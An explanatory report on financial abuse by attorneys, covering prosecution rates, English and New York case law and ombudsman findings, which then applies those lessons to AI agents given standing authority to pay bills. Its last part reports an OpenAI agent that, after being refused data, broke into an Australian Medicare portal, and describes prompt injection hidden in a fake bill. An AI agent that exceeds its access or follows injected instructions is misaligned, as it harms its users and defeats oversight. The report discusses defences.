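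A speaker at the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, said that almost three quarters of the caseworkers in a study found the police less willing to help with financial exploitation than with physical abuse or neglect. The reasons the caseworkers had heard included that the older person had allowed her son to write cheques, that there were "power of attorney issues", that older people made poor witnesses, and that the loss was below $100,000.

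That last figure came from a caseworker's complaint and is not an official threshold. If prosecutors did apply it, they would turn down most thefts by attorneys, because the median loss to fiduciaries in the American bank reports was $33,800.

Next Avenue's *Why Elder Financial Abuse is Such a Slippery Crime* quotes Page Ulrey, a Seattle prosecutor, who told a Senate committee that her profession lacked both the knowledge and the resources for elder financial abuse cases. This may be improving. The National District Attorneys Association's *Prosecuting Elder Abuse* (2026), a survey of 244 American prosecutors, found that nearly half of the offices had a prosecutor or unit for elder abuse, up from 28 per cent. However, offices that care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, and having a specialist does not guarantee more prosecutions.

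### How often prosecutors bring charges

Craft writes that prosecutors take up only one in seven of the cases referred to them. He attributes this to "one study", which he neither names nor describes and which is hard to identify. Because the figure appears in a passage about powers of attorney, readers could easily take it as the prosecution rate for abuse by attorneys, but they can't rely on it for that without knowing which cases the study counted.

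The study by Jackson and Hafemeister is a more reliable source, although it is small and covers more than theft. Among 71 cases of elder abuse in domestic settings, the police were involved in 54 per cent and prosecutors brought charges in 18 per cent, or about 13 cases. If the police were involved in all the cases that were charged, about a third of police cases led to charges, well above one in seven.

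Physical abuse was significantly more likely to lead to a prosecution than financial exploitation alone. When a relative had combined exploitation with violence or neglect, prosecutors pursued the assault rather than the theft. The prosecution rate for a son who misuses a power of attorney without violence or neglect is therefore probably below 18 per cent.

The authorities also already knew about these cases. In New York, only about one case of financial exploitation in 44 had reached an agency. If prosecutors charged 18 per cent of the reported cases, about one case in 240 would lead to a prosecution. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies of different kinds of abuse, but most thieves evidently have little reason to expect a trial.

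A better figure would require more detailed records. Keilitz and colleagues found that most American criminal justice agencies did not separate financial crimes against older people from those against other adults, or misuse of a power of attorney from card fraud and identity theft. English convictions for fraud by abuse of position would not give a rate for attorneys either, because the offence also covers other people, such as a bookkeeper who steals from an employer.

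### Proving that an authorised payment was a crime

Section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006 created the offence of fraud by abuse of position in England and Wales. The prosecution must prove three things:

- The defendant held a position in which people would expect him to safeguard someone else's financial interests, or at least not to act against them.
- He dishonestly abused that position.
- He intended the abuse to bring a gain to himself or someone else, or to cause another person a loss or the risk of one.

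An attorney who manages a donor's money holds such a position. The intended gain or loss does not have to happen, and the abuse can be a failure to act. For instance, an attorney who moves into the donor's flat and dishonestly never charges himself rent could commit the offence. The maximum sentence is ten years.

An attorney can also commit theft, which carries up to seven years in prison. People generally can't steal land under the Theft Act 1968, but the Act makes an exception for someone who has a power of attorney to sell it and betrays the owner's trust.

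Many of these cases depend on whether the attorney was dishonest. The Court of Appeal confirmed the current test in 2020, in an appeal by David Barton, a nursing home owner who had defrauded elderly residents. The jury first decides what the defendant knew or believed about the facts. It then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider his conduct dishonest, even if he would not. A son who pays himself £1,500 a month therefore can't rely on his own low standards. But if he genuinely believed that his mother had agreed to pay him for looking after her, the jury must judge his conduct in light of that belief.

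This defence is much easier to raise with a power of attorney than with a stolen bank card, because the son had permission to use the account. Craft points out that a document giving the attorney wide authority, especially over gifts, may create a reasonable doubt that he exceeded it. The donor could say whether she had agreed to a payment, but by the trial she may be dead or unable to remember. If she can testify, the defence may argue that her suspicions are a symptom of dementia.

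### The prosecution of Anthony Marshall

The New York prosecution of Anthony Marshall succeeded without evidence from the donor, his mother Brooke Astor. Astor, a philanthropist, died in 2007 at the age of 105. Marshall, her only child, had managed her money under a power of attorney. In 2006 his son Philip asked a court to appoint a guardian for her, alleging that Marshall was neglecting her care. The guardianship case ended in a settlement, but prosecutors later charged Marshall and a lawyer, Francis Morrissey.

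The most serious crime the jury convicted Marshall of was first-degree grand larceny, which means stealing more than $1 million. Prosecutors said he used his authority to give himself a retrospective pay rise of about $1 million for managing his mother's finances. They had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he took the money wrongfully and intended to keep it. His lawyers argued that he had the authority to make the payments and that his mother loved him and wanted him to have the money.

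Since Astor could not testify, the jury heard about her mental decline from doctors, staff and friends, including Henry Kissinger. After a trial of about five months in 2009, the jury convicted Marshall on most of the charges. It also convicted Morrissey, whose offences included forging her signature on a change to her will. The judge sentenced both men to one to three years in prison. Marshall went to prison in 2013, at 89, and left on medical parole after about two months.

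A 2012 settlement over Astor's estate reduced Marshall's share to about $14.5 million, less than half of what he had stood to inherit, and released about $100 million for charities. The dispute was partly about which of her wills was valid, so it is unclear how much of the reduction was repayment of stolen money. The case is also a poor guide for most families, because few donors have household staff who can describe their condition year by year, or an estate large enough to pay for litigation on this scale.

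### Gifts to oneself in Matter of Ferrara

A civil court doesn't have to find that the attorney stole the money. In *Matter of Ferrara* (2006), New York's highest court decided whether an attorney with express permission to make himself unlimited gifts could take almost everything the principal owned.

George Ferrara, a retired stockbroker, made a will in 1999 that left his estate to the Salvation Army. In January 2000, seriously ill, he appointed his brother and his nephew Dominick as attorneys, with authority to act separately. He initialed an added clause that let them make unlimited gifts to themselves. By the time he died, less than three weeks later, Dominick had transferred about $820,000 of George's assets to himself. Dominick said that his uncle had wanted him to have the money.

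The Salvation Army asked for the money back and lost in two lower courts, which thought the added clause was enough. New York's highest court disagreed because the state's statute at the time required a gift by an attorney to be in the donor's best interest, meaning that it should carry out the donor's financial, estate or tax plans. The added clause removed the limit on the amount but not this duty. The gifts to Dominick left his uncle with almost nothing and contradicted a will the uncle had made only months earlier.

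The court sent the case back to the lower court, and its judgment does not state how much money was recovered. New York has since rewritten the statute, so a similar case today would depend on different wording. The judgment is still useful against an attorney who says "the document allowed it", because permission to make a gift did not prove that the gift served the donor. That principle was easier to apply here because Ferrara had made a recent will. If the will had left everything to Dominick, the same transfers might have looked like early inheritance.

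### Undue influence in Naidoo v Barton

David Barton also took assets from his own parents, Dr and Mrs Naidoo. In 1997 they told their solicitors that they had given him full power of attorney for the rest of their lives, but they signed the most damaging documents themselves. The High Court case *Naidoo v Barton* (2023) was therefore about undue influence, meaning abuse of his hold over his parents, rather than whether he had exceeded his authority as attorney. His brother Charan, the sole beneficiary of their mother's last will, argued that Barton had obtained the documents through such influence.

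In a claim of undue influence in the English courts, the claimant must first show that the victim trusted or depended on the other person, and that the transaction is not easily explained by the ordinary motives of people in that relationship. The other person must then produce evidence that the victim decided freely. A power of attorney helps the claimant because it is good evidence of trust.

The judge reached these conclusions:

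| Transaction | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of shares in the nursing home company, 1992 | Stands | His parents did not yet depend on him, and he had agreed to pay some of their debts |
| Agreement fixing both parents' wills in his favour, 1998 | Set aside | They depended on him, and only he gained from it |
| Agreement giving him and his wife almost all his mother's assets, 2000 | Undue influence proved | She gave up even the right to stay in her home |
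| Trusts of three insurance policies, 2000 | Undue influence proved | She made them to carry out the 2000 agreement |

The 2000 agreement promised Mrs Naidoo £1,000 a month and permission to live in her house in return for her assets. Barton could end that permission if he reasonably thought he needed to sell the house. An independent solicitor had spent hours advising her about the agreement. The judge inferred that the advice was competent and that she understood the risks, but found that she trusted her son too deeply for any lawyer to free her from his influence. This suggests that safeguards relying on a conversation at signing, including the one with a certificate provider in England, may not protect someone under this kind of influence.

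Charan's allegation of fraud failed. According to Mrs Naidoo and a friend who witnessed her signature, Barton had shown her only the signature page and said that a judge needed a sample. The friend did not give evidence, and Mrs Naidoo had died in 2016. The judge thought their account implausible because she had already received legal advice about the agreement. Mrs Naidoo had been a victim of undue influence, but the evidence did not establish that Barton had deceived her in this way. An investigator who records a witness's account early could make a real difference in such a case.

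When the High Court gave judgment, more than twenty years after the 2000 agreement, the family still did not have the money. Barton was serving 17 years for his crimes against the nursing home residents, who had lost many millions of pounds. A court had frozen his assets, and some of what his mother gave him might count as the proceeds of crime. The High Court therefore postponed deciding the practical consequences until the authorities had had a chance to comment, and it did not name a sum for him to repay.

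### What is left to recover

Winning in court only helps if the attorney can pay. If he used the donor's money to buy something that still exists, a court may be able to give her a claim to it or order its sale. Joe's house and bulldozer could still have had some value, but nobody could get back the money he had lost at the casino. There appears to be no published recovery rate for either country. Craft expects most successful claims to recover only part of the loss, which seems right, since many attorneys steal because they are short of money.

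Suppose Martin has taken £60,000 from his mother, Joan, and has £20,000 left. If her deputy spends £15,000 on lawyers and Martin can't pay those costs as well, Joan ends up only £5,000 better off even if the court orders him to repay everything. If he spends another £5,000 before the hearing, she gains nothing. A court order freezing his assets at the start may therefore be worth more to her than a larger judgment two years later, though the application costs money too. Joan also can't claim on a security bond, as she normally could if Martin had been her deputy rather than her attorney.

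American courts could reduce some of the delay. Keilitz and colleagues recommend standard orders that specify how an attorney must present his accounts, limits on extensions of time, and funding for independent people to investigate and check that he complies. These measures would make it harder for him to take a year to produce unsorted receipts, but they could not replace money already gone.

### Attorneys who have done nothing wrong

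Investigations can also hurt honest attorneys. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates complaints about English councils. Its *Oldham Metropolitan Borough Council (25 001 396)* (2026) concerned Ms X, who shared a lasting power of attorney with her sister, Ms M, for their mother's care and money. Oldham council was paying for the mother's care home.

In spring 2024 the council's funding panel recommended reporting Ms X to the OPG. The panel was worried that she had refused to let staff give her mother medication for pain and behaviour. In July, after the sisters had disagreed about their mother's care, the council made the report and opened its own safeguarding enquiry, neither of which was about stolen money.

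The council did not tell Ms X about the enquiry, although it recorded that it had. She found out late in 2024, when a social worker mentioned it in a meeting. Her mother died that November, which ended both investigations. The OPG told Ms X that it would have taken no action anyway, because it had received no evidence to support the concerns. She complained to the council in January 2025 and got no reply until August.

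On 11 May 2026 the ombudsman found that the council should have told Ms X about the allegations and given her a chance to respond. The council agreed to pay her £250. The ombudsman did not criticise the decision to report her, because a council has to be able to raise a concern before it has proof. Nor did it ask the council to remove the allegations from her mother's records. Ms X said the affair had damaged her health and put her professional status at risk. A symbolic £250 is not much for that, especially as neither investigation reached a formal conclusion that could clear her name.

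CASCAIDr's *Oldham MBC criticised for failure to inform a relative about safeguarding concerns*, a commentary from a legal advice organisation, argues that the ombudsman should have gone further. An attorney with authority over health decisions may be entitled to refuse medication for the donor, and a council that disagrees should apply promptly to the Court of Protection. The argument is strong for disputes over care, where the attorney's decision is known and a judge can rule on it. It is less useful for suspected theft, because there may be nothing for a judge to decide until someone has seen the accounts.

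Local Government Lawyer's *Council conducted “inadequate” and “biased” safeguarding investigation, Ombudsman finds* reports that, in another case, Cornwall Council agreed to erase from its records any finding that a man had financially abused his mother. He may not have been her attorney, but an attorney could face the same kind of mistake. A wrong finding might lead a bank to refuse the attorney's instructions or a sister to try to remove him.

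No one knows how many honest attorneys go through this. If only half of the roughly 2,450 OPG investigations that needed no further action were unfounded, that would be more than 1,200 in a year, lasting nine months on average. Most of those attorneys would have had to keep paying the donor's bills while under suspicion.

Telling every attorney about an investigation immediately would be fairer to the innocent, but it would also give a thief time to move money or invent receipts. When the concern is financial, investigators could get the bank records first and then ask the attorney to explain particular payments. By then it would be too late for a dishonest attorney to tamper with the evidence, and an honest one could often answer within a week.

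## Standing authority given to AI agents

Some people now give software the kind of broad permission that a donor gives an attorney. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can answer questions and also take actions such as buying goods or paying a bill. A standing grant is authority that someone gives once and the agent can use many times without new approval for each action.

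According to VentureBeat, AI agents in September 2025 still usually stopped before a purchase and waited for the user to approve it. Technology and payment companies have been working on ways for AI agents to pay while the user is away.

Suppose Nadia, who is 45 and has full mental capacity, lets an AI agent pay her household bills for a year. Her six suppliers each bill her monthly, for about £400 in total. Nobody appears to have tested the safeguards for powers of attorney on AI agents, so applying the evidence about attorneys to Nadia's agent requires inference.

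### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way for Nadia to give the agent access to her account is to share her bank password or let it use a browser in which she has already logged in. The bank then records the agent's payments as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online login standards, warns that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. A bank has the same problem when a son uses his mother's password. Agents that click through web pages as a person would, such as OpenAI's Operator, also bypass the permission checks that services build for other software.

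Another way is an access token, a digital credential that works only for stated purposes. Many calendar apps already get access like this, under a standard called OAuth:

1. Nadia logs in on her bank's own page, so the agent never sees her password.
2. The bank shows her what the agent is asking to do, and she agrees.
3. The bank issues a token limited to those permissions.
4. The agent presents the token with each request, and the bank checks it.

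South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that OAuth had to let access continue after the user went offline, so it suits a standing grant. They propose adding a delegation token that Nadia would sign. It would identify her and the particular agent, list the agent's permissions, and include an expiry date or a place where services could check whether she had revoked it.

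The third way is a signed payment mandate. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with 60 other organisations in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can pay for an absent user:

1. The agent drafts conditions, such as a budget, and the user signs them. This is an open mandate.
2. When the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase.
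3. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's conditions. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment.
4. The merchant returns a receipt for the purchase, and the company that processes the merchant's payments returns a signed receipt for the payment.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent that buys two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. Household bills recur, but an early AP2 roadmap left standard arrangements for recurring payments to later versions, and the general rules of version 0.2 don't allow an agent to approve several purchases with one open mandate. Nadia would therefore need a new mandate for each bill or terms written specially for repeated payments.

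*Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's authority before it acts, mentions two competitors to AP2, one from OpenAI and Stripe and the other from Visa. AP2's developers have published working sample code and are passing the standard to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. AP2 won't help Nadia unless her bank and her gas company adopt it.

### The check when Nadia agrees

Before an AP2 agent can buy something in the user's absence, it must repeat back what it expects to buy, and the user must confirm, for example with a fingerprint. The consent screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. England bars attorneys from certifying their own powers for what seems to be the same reason, which is that whoever receives the authority should not control the check on it.

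But no independent person asks Nadia whether she understands, and she may click through the screen without reading it. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue" when too many requests cause it. According to South's paper for the OpenID Foundation, a person with dozens of agents could face thousands of decisions a day. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the existing standards, concludes that sending each request to the user's phone cannot keep pace with agents working on their own.

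This objection is much weaker for household bills. Six suppliers send Nadia about 72 bills a year, so she could approve every one in a few minutes a month. She would lose some convenience, but she could keep most of it by approving only bills that were unusually large or from a new supplier.

South and colleagues suggest letting people write instructions in plain language, which a language model would turn into exact rules for them to approve. A user might write "pay the usual household bills" and receive a list of suppliers and amounts. The researchers don't consider plain-language instructions reliable enough to enforce by themselves, and they accept that users may miss errors in the translated rules.

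The certificate provider in the case of KA asked only whether KA was happy, which suggests that a ticked box is poor evidence of understanding. The bank could make Nadia type the monthly limit herself. It could also ask her to confirm the list again after six months, because she may have moved house or changed supplier by then.

### A register and a start condition

Microsoft and Okta already sell systems that companies can use to list their AI agents and control what each one may do. There seems to be no public register of agents that act for households.

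*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running copy of an agent an ID that could link it to the person or company responsible. Chan, Wei and colleagues also ask whether some IDs should be recorded in a registry. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard format for showing who gave an agent its authority and whether that agent passed any of it to another agent.

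Official work is at an early stage and mostly concerns businesses. The American standards agency NIST published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft outlines a proposed project, and in it NIST asks how organisations should control agents that can enter their systems. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

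England's register of powers suggests that a list alone would not help Nadia much, because a bank that checked it once could miss a later revocation. *Provable Authority* proposes a live check before every payment, which would be more useful. A computer could run this check far more often than a bank clerk could.

Registration can also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. They cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An agent's ID could also attract attackers if it helped them find wealthy users. Ireland's register carries a similar risk, because it could reveal who has lost capacity.

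Nadia could also make each payment depend on a start condition. AP2 mandates already allow this, for example by letting an agent buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. She might allow a payment only when a bill has arrived and is within 20 per cent of the previous one.

Such a condition is much easier to test than a donor's loss of capacity, which activates most springing powers. But the source of the evidence matters in both cases. An attorney who is allowed to decide whether the donor has lost capacity can activate his own power. Similarly, if Nadia's agent alone checks whether a bill is real, a convincing fake will satisfy the condition. The bank should get the amount directly from the supplier where it can.

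A condition can also block a payment that Nadia wants, such as a January gas bill that is 60 per cent higher because of cold weather. South's paper suggests letting routine requests through and sending unusual ones to the user for approval, which seems better than refusing them outright.

### Records, and how long a breach went unnoticed

An agent can record everything it does. In a dispute, AP2's signed mandates and receipts would give Nadia good evidence of what she authorised, what the agent bought and what the merchant accepted. The specification leaves open how long companies must keep this evidence and how she would get it.

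If the agent shares Nadia's login, the records name only her. South's paper recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent, which would let an investigator see which of them made a payment.

Attorneys in England must keep accounts, but usually nobody asks to see them. An AI agent's records can also go unread, as a breach of an Australian government website in 2026 showed.

The breach did not involve a user's standing grant. The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of its public models, and it had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

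- **19 June (18 June in the United States):** The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review that covered billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
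- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The government therefore heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems missed the breach.

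This incident shows that a company can hold the records of a breach for weeks before anyone discovers the breach, and that the people affected may have to wait for the company to tell them. Nadia should therefore get her payment records from her bank as well as from the company that runs her agent. One incident cannot show how often agents exceed their authority.

Even complete records would not reveal every error. If the agent pays a fake water bill for £180, the bill, the receipt and the bank statement will all agree. Similarly, a dishonest attorney can use an inflated invoice to make his accounts balance.

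### Someone else to watch

Some software for building agents already includes what Chan and colleagues call an oversight layer. This flags actions that may need attention and lets the user or someone else reject them, so Nadia could in principle name her sister. For now, her sister's most practical option may be an alert from Nadia's bank, though few British providers offered such alerts in October 2025.

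The record of human monitors suggests that the sister would protect Nadia much better if she could stop payments as well as see them. Chan and colleagues caution that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or hard to understand, so she should probably hear only about new suppliers and unusual amounts.

A trusted automated system could also review the agent's payments. It could check every bill and block a payment before the money left. But it might not be independent, because a monitor built on the same model as the agent might accept the same fake invoice, just as an attorney's wife might accept his explanations when she is supposed to be checking on him.

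Chan and colleagues think AI companies could hesitate to let users restrict agents' profitable activities, such as making transactions or viewing advertisements. A bank or a relative has less reason to avoid such restrictions.

### Limits that the bank enforces

A limit works better if the agent cannot change it. In an example from South and colleagues, a user who wants an agent to book a flight could put her card number in its instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but she would then depend on the agent to obey. They recommend storing the card with the booking service, which can enforce a spending limit. In AP2, the merchant and the company that supplies the card details check the user's conditions in ordinary code.

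The choice of limit makes a large difference. Suppose Nadia's bank lets her add these restrictions one at a time:

| Restrictions in force | Most that the agent could send in one day |
|---|---|
| £250 for each payment | Everything in the account, £250 at a time |
| The same, with ten payments a month | £2,500 |
| The same, with a total of £600 a month | £600 |
| The same, with payments only to her six suppliers | £600, all of it to her suppliers |

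The last restriction is probably the most useful, because money paid by mistake to Nadia's real gas company will usually appear as credit on her account. The bank must hold the suppliers' account details itself, or a scammer could use a fake email to get the agent to change them.

A total limit also has to work when several copies of an agent act at once. Suppose £200 of Nadia's £600 remains for the month. Two copies check the balance at the same moment, and each pays a different £180 bill, which takes her total to £760. *Provable Authority* proposes setting the money aside before each payment. The first request would reserve £180, leaving £20, and the system would refuse the second.

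If banks build such controls for AI agents, they could also offer them to attorneys and carers, who could rarely get them in October 2025.

There is little direct evidence from powers of attorney on how well spending limits work. They are attractive mainly because they cap the loss even if every other check fails. If an agent misused Nadia's £600 monthly allowance for the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, she could lose up to £2,400, because that period falls in four calendar months. If the agent had full access to her account, she could lose all her savings in the first minute.

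### Taking the authority back

Nadia can end a shared login by changing her password and logging out any device or browser that is still connected. Revoking a token is easy if her bank checks with the issuer every time the token is used, but some services don't check and will accept a token until it expires.

Revoking access gets harder if the agent passes part of its job to another agent. Suppose Nadia's agent asks a second one to deal with her energy supplier and gives it a more limited token. Nadia then cancels the first agent's access. Her bank refuses that agent's next payment, but the energy supplier can check the second token offline and has not been told of the cancellation, so it continues to accept the second agent's instructions. South's paper calls revocation in such arrangements "largely unsolved".

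The paper describes several partial remedies. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service warn others that access has ended, but only participating services receive the warning. A token can also be limited to a small number of uses. If the second agent's token had two uses left when Nadia cancelled, the agent could act at most twice more, no matter how long news of the cancellation took to arrive.

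AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish its task. If Nadia used a separate mandate for each bill, each could expire within days, while a single mandate for the year could stay open for months after she had forgotten about it.

A donor who revokes a power of attorney has a similar problem, because she has to work out which banks to tell. Nadia could have an easier task if every service checked her agent's authority in one place, since she would then need to cancel it only once. If she has given the agent a separate login for each supplier, she has to work out which suppliers to contact.

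### How an agent differs from an attorney

An AI agent lacks the usual motives of a relative who steals, such as gambling debts or wanting an inheritance early, but the company behind it may have interests of its own. For instance, if the company earns commission from an energy supplier, it could design the agent to favour that supplier over a cheaper one. This would be a conflict of interest rather than theft, and it might be hard to spot because each bill would be genuine.

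AI agents are also much faster than people. A son who takes £1,500 a month from his mother's account needs ten months to take £15,000, and her bank or his sister might notice in that time. If a bank processed one £250 payment a second, an AI agent could send £15,000 in a minute. Checks that depend on someone reading a monthly statement are therefore weaker against an AI agent, so limits that apply before payment matter more.

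A company can run many copies of the same agent, so a fault in a popular one could cause thousands of wrong payments on the same day, whereas an attorney who misunderstands his duties harms one donor. The fault might also be easier to discover, because a bank could detect thousands of identical mistakes, and the company could then fix every copy with one update. Thefts by different attorneys have no common cause to find and fix.

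Outsiders can mislead an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A fake water bill might contain instructions, invisible to Nadia, to send the money to a new account. Con artists deceive attorneys too, but an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of an agent can try it on every other copy. The AP2 specification therefore treats the agent as a possible attacker.

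Unlike many donors, such as those with advanced dementia, Nadia can read her statements, question a payment and cancel the agent at any time. But people often hand over a chore to stop thinking about it, and Nadia may not open a statement all year. A short alert after each payment would help her more than it would help someone who could no longer understand it.

Nadia might also lose capacity during the year, for example after a stroke. It is unclear how the law would then treat the agent's authority, but the bank would probably keep accepting its token because nobody had told it to stop. That could be useful while the agent was paying the right bills, although Nadia, like many donors of durable powers, would be unable to check what it was doing. An expiry date would at least force somebody to review the arrangement within a year.

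### Who pays for a wrong payment

Chan and colleagues state that AI agents are not legal entities, so Nadia cannot sue hers. She would need a claim against a person or company, such as the developer, the bank or whoever received the money. A large company is more likely than an indebted son to be able to pay, but she would have to show that it was responsible, and its terms of service may limit her claim.

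South and colleagues draw on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Under the rule of apparent authority, a person can be bound by her representative's actions if others reasonably believe she authorised them, even if she did not. The rule spares businesses from investigating every representative they deal with. The researchers think it is uncertain how courts will apply the rule to AI agents, and they argue that a token that a shop can verify would reduce the reliance on appearances.

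Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information its online chatbot had given a customer. The judge disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own system. The ruling makes it harder for companies to blame their software, but Nadia's case would be different, since the agent acts for her and the company receiving the payment may have done nothing wrong.

When a bank pays an attorney in good faith, the donor usually bears any loss the attorney cannot repay. If courts or payment companies took the same approach to AI agents, Nadia would bear the loss from any payment within the limits she had signed. PayPal says accountability should lie with real-world parties, such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, rather than with the agent, but that does not settle which of them should pay.

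Reversing the payment would often be better for Nadia than suing. Banks can already void some fraudulent transactions, and Chan and colleagues propose broader ways to undo agents' actions. They recognise that merchants may resist because they would not know which sales were final, and that users and developers might take less care if mistakes were easy to reverse. They suggest insurance with an excess, so that users would pay the first part of any loss and still have some reason to be careful.

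A British government plan for AI in financial services, published in July 2026, recommends a trust framework for payments by AI agents. *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, says the framework should cover legal liability, checks on agents and ways for machines to authenticate each other. The chancellor who published the plan has since left office, but techUK expects the work to continue. Mastercard has chosen Britain for the first European launch of its payment tools for agents, so people there may be using them before anyone has settled who is liable for agents' mistakes.
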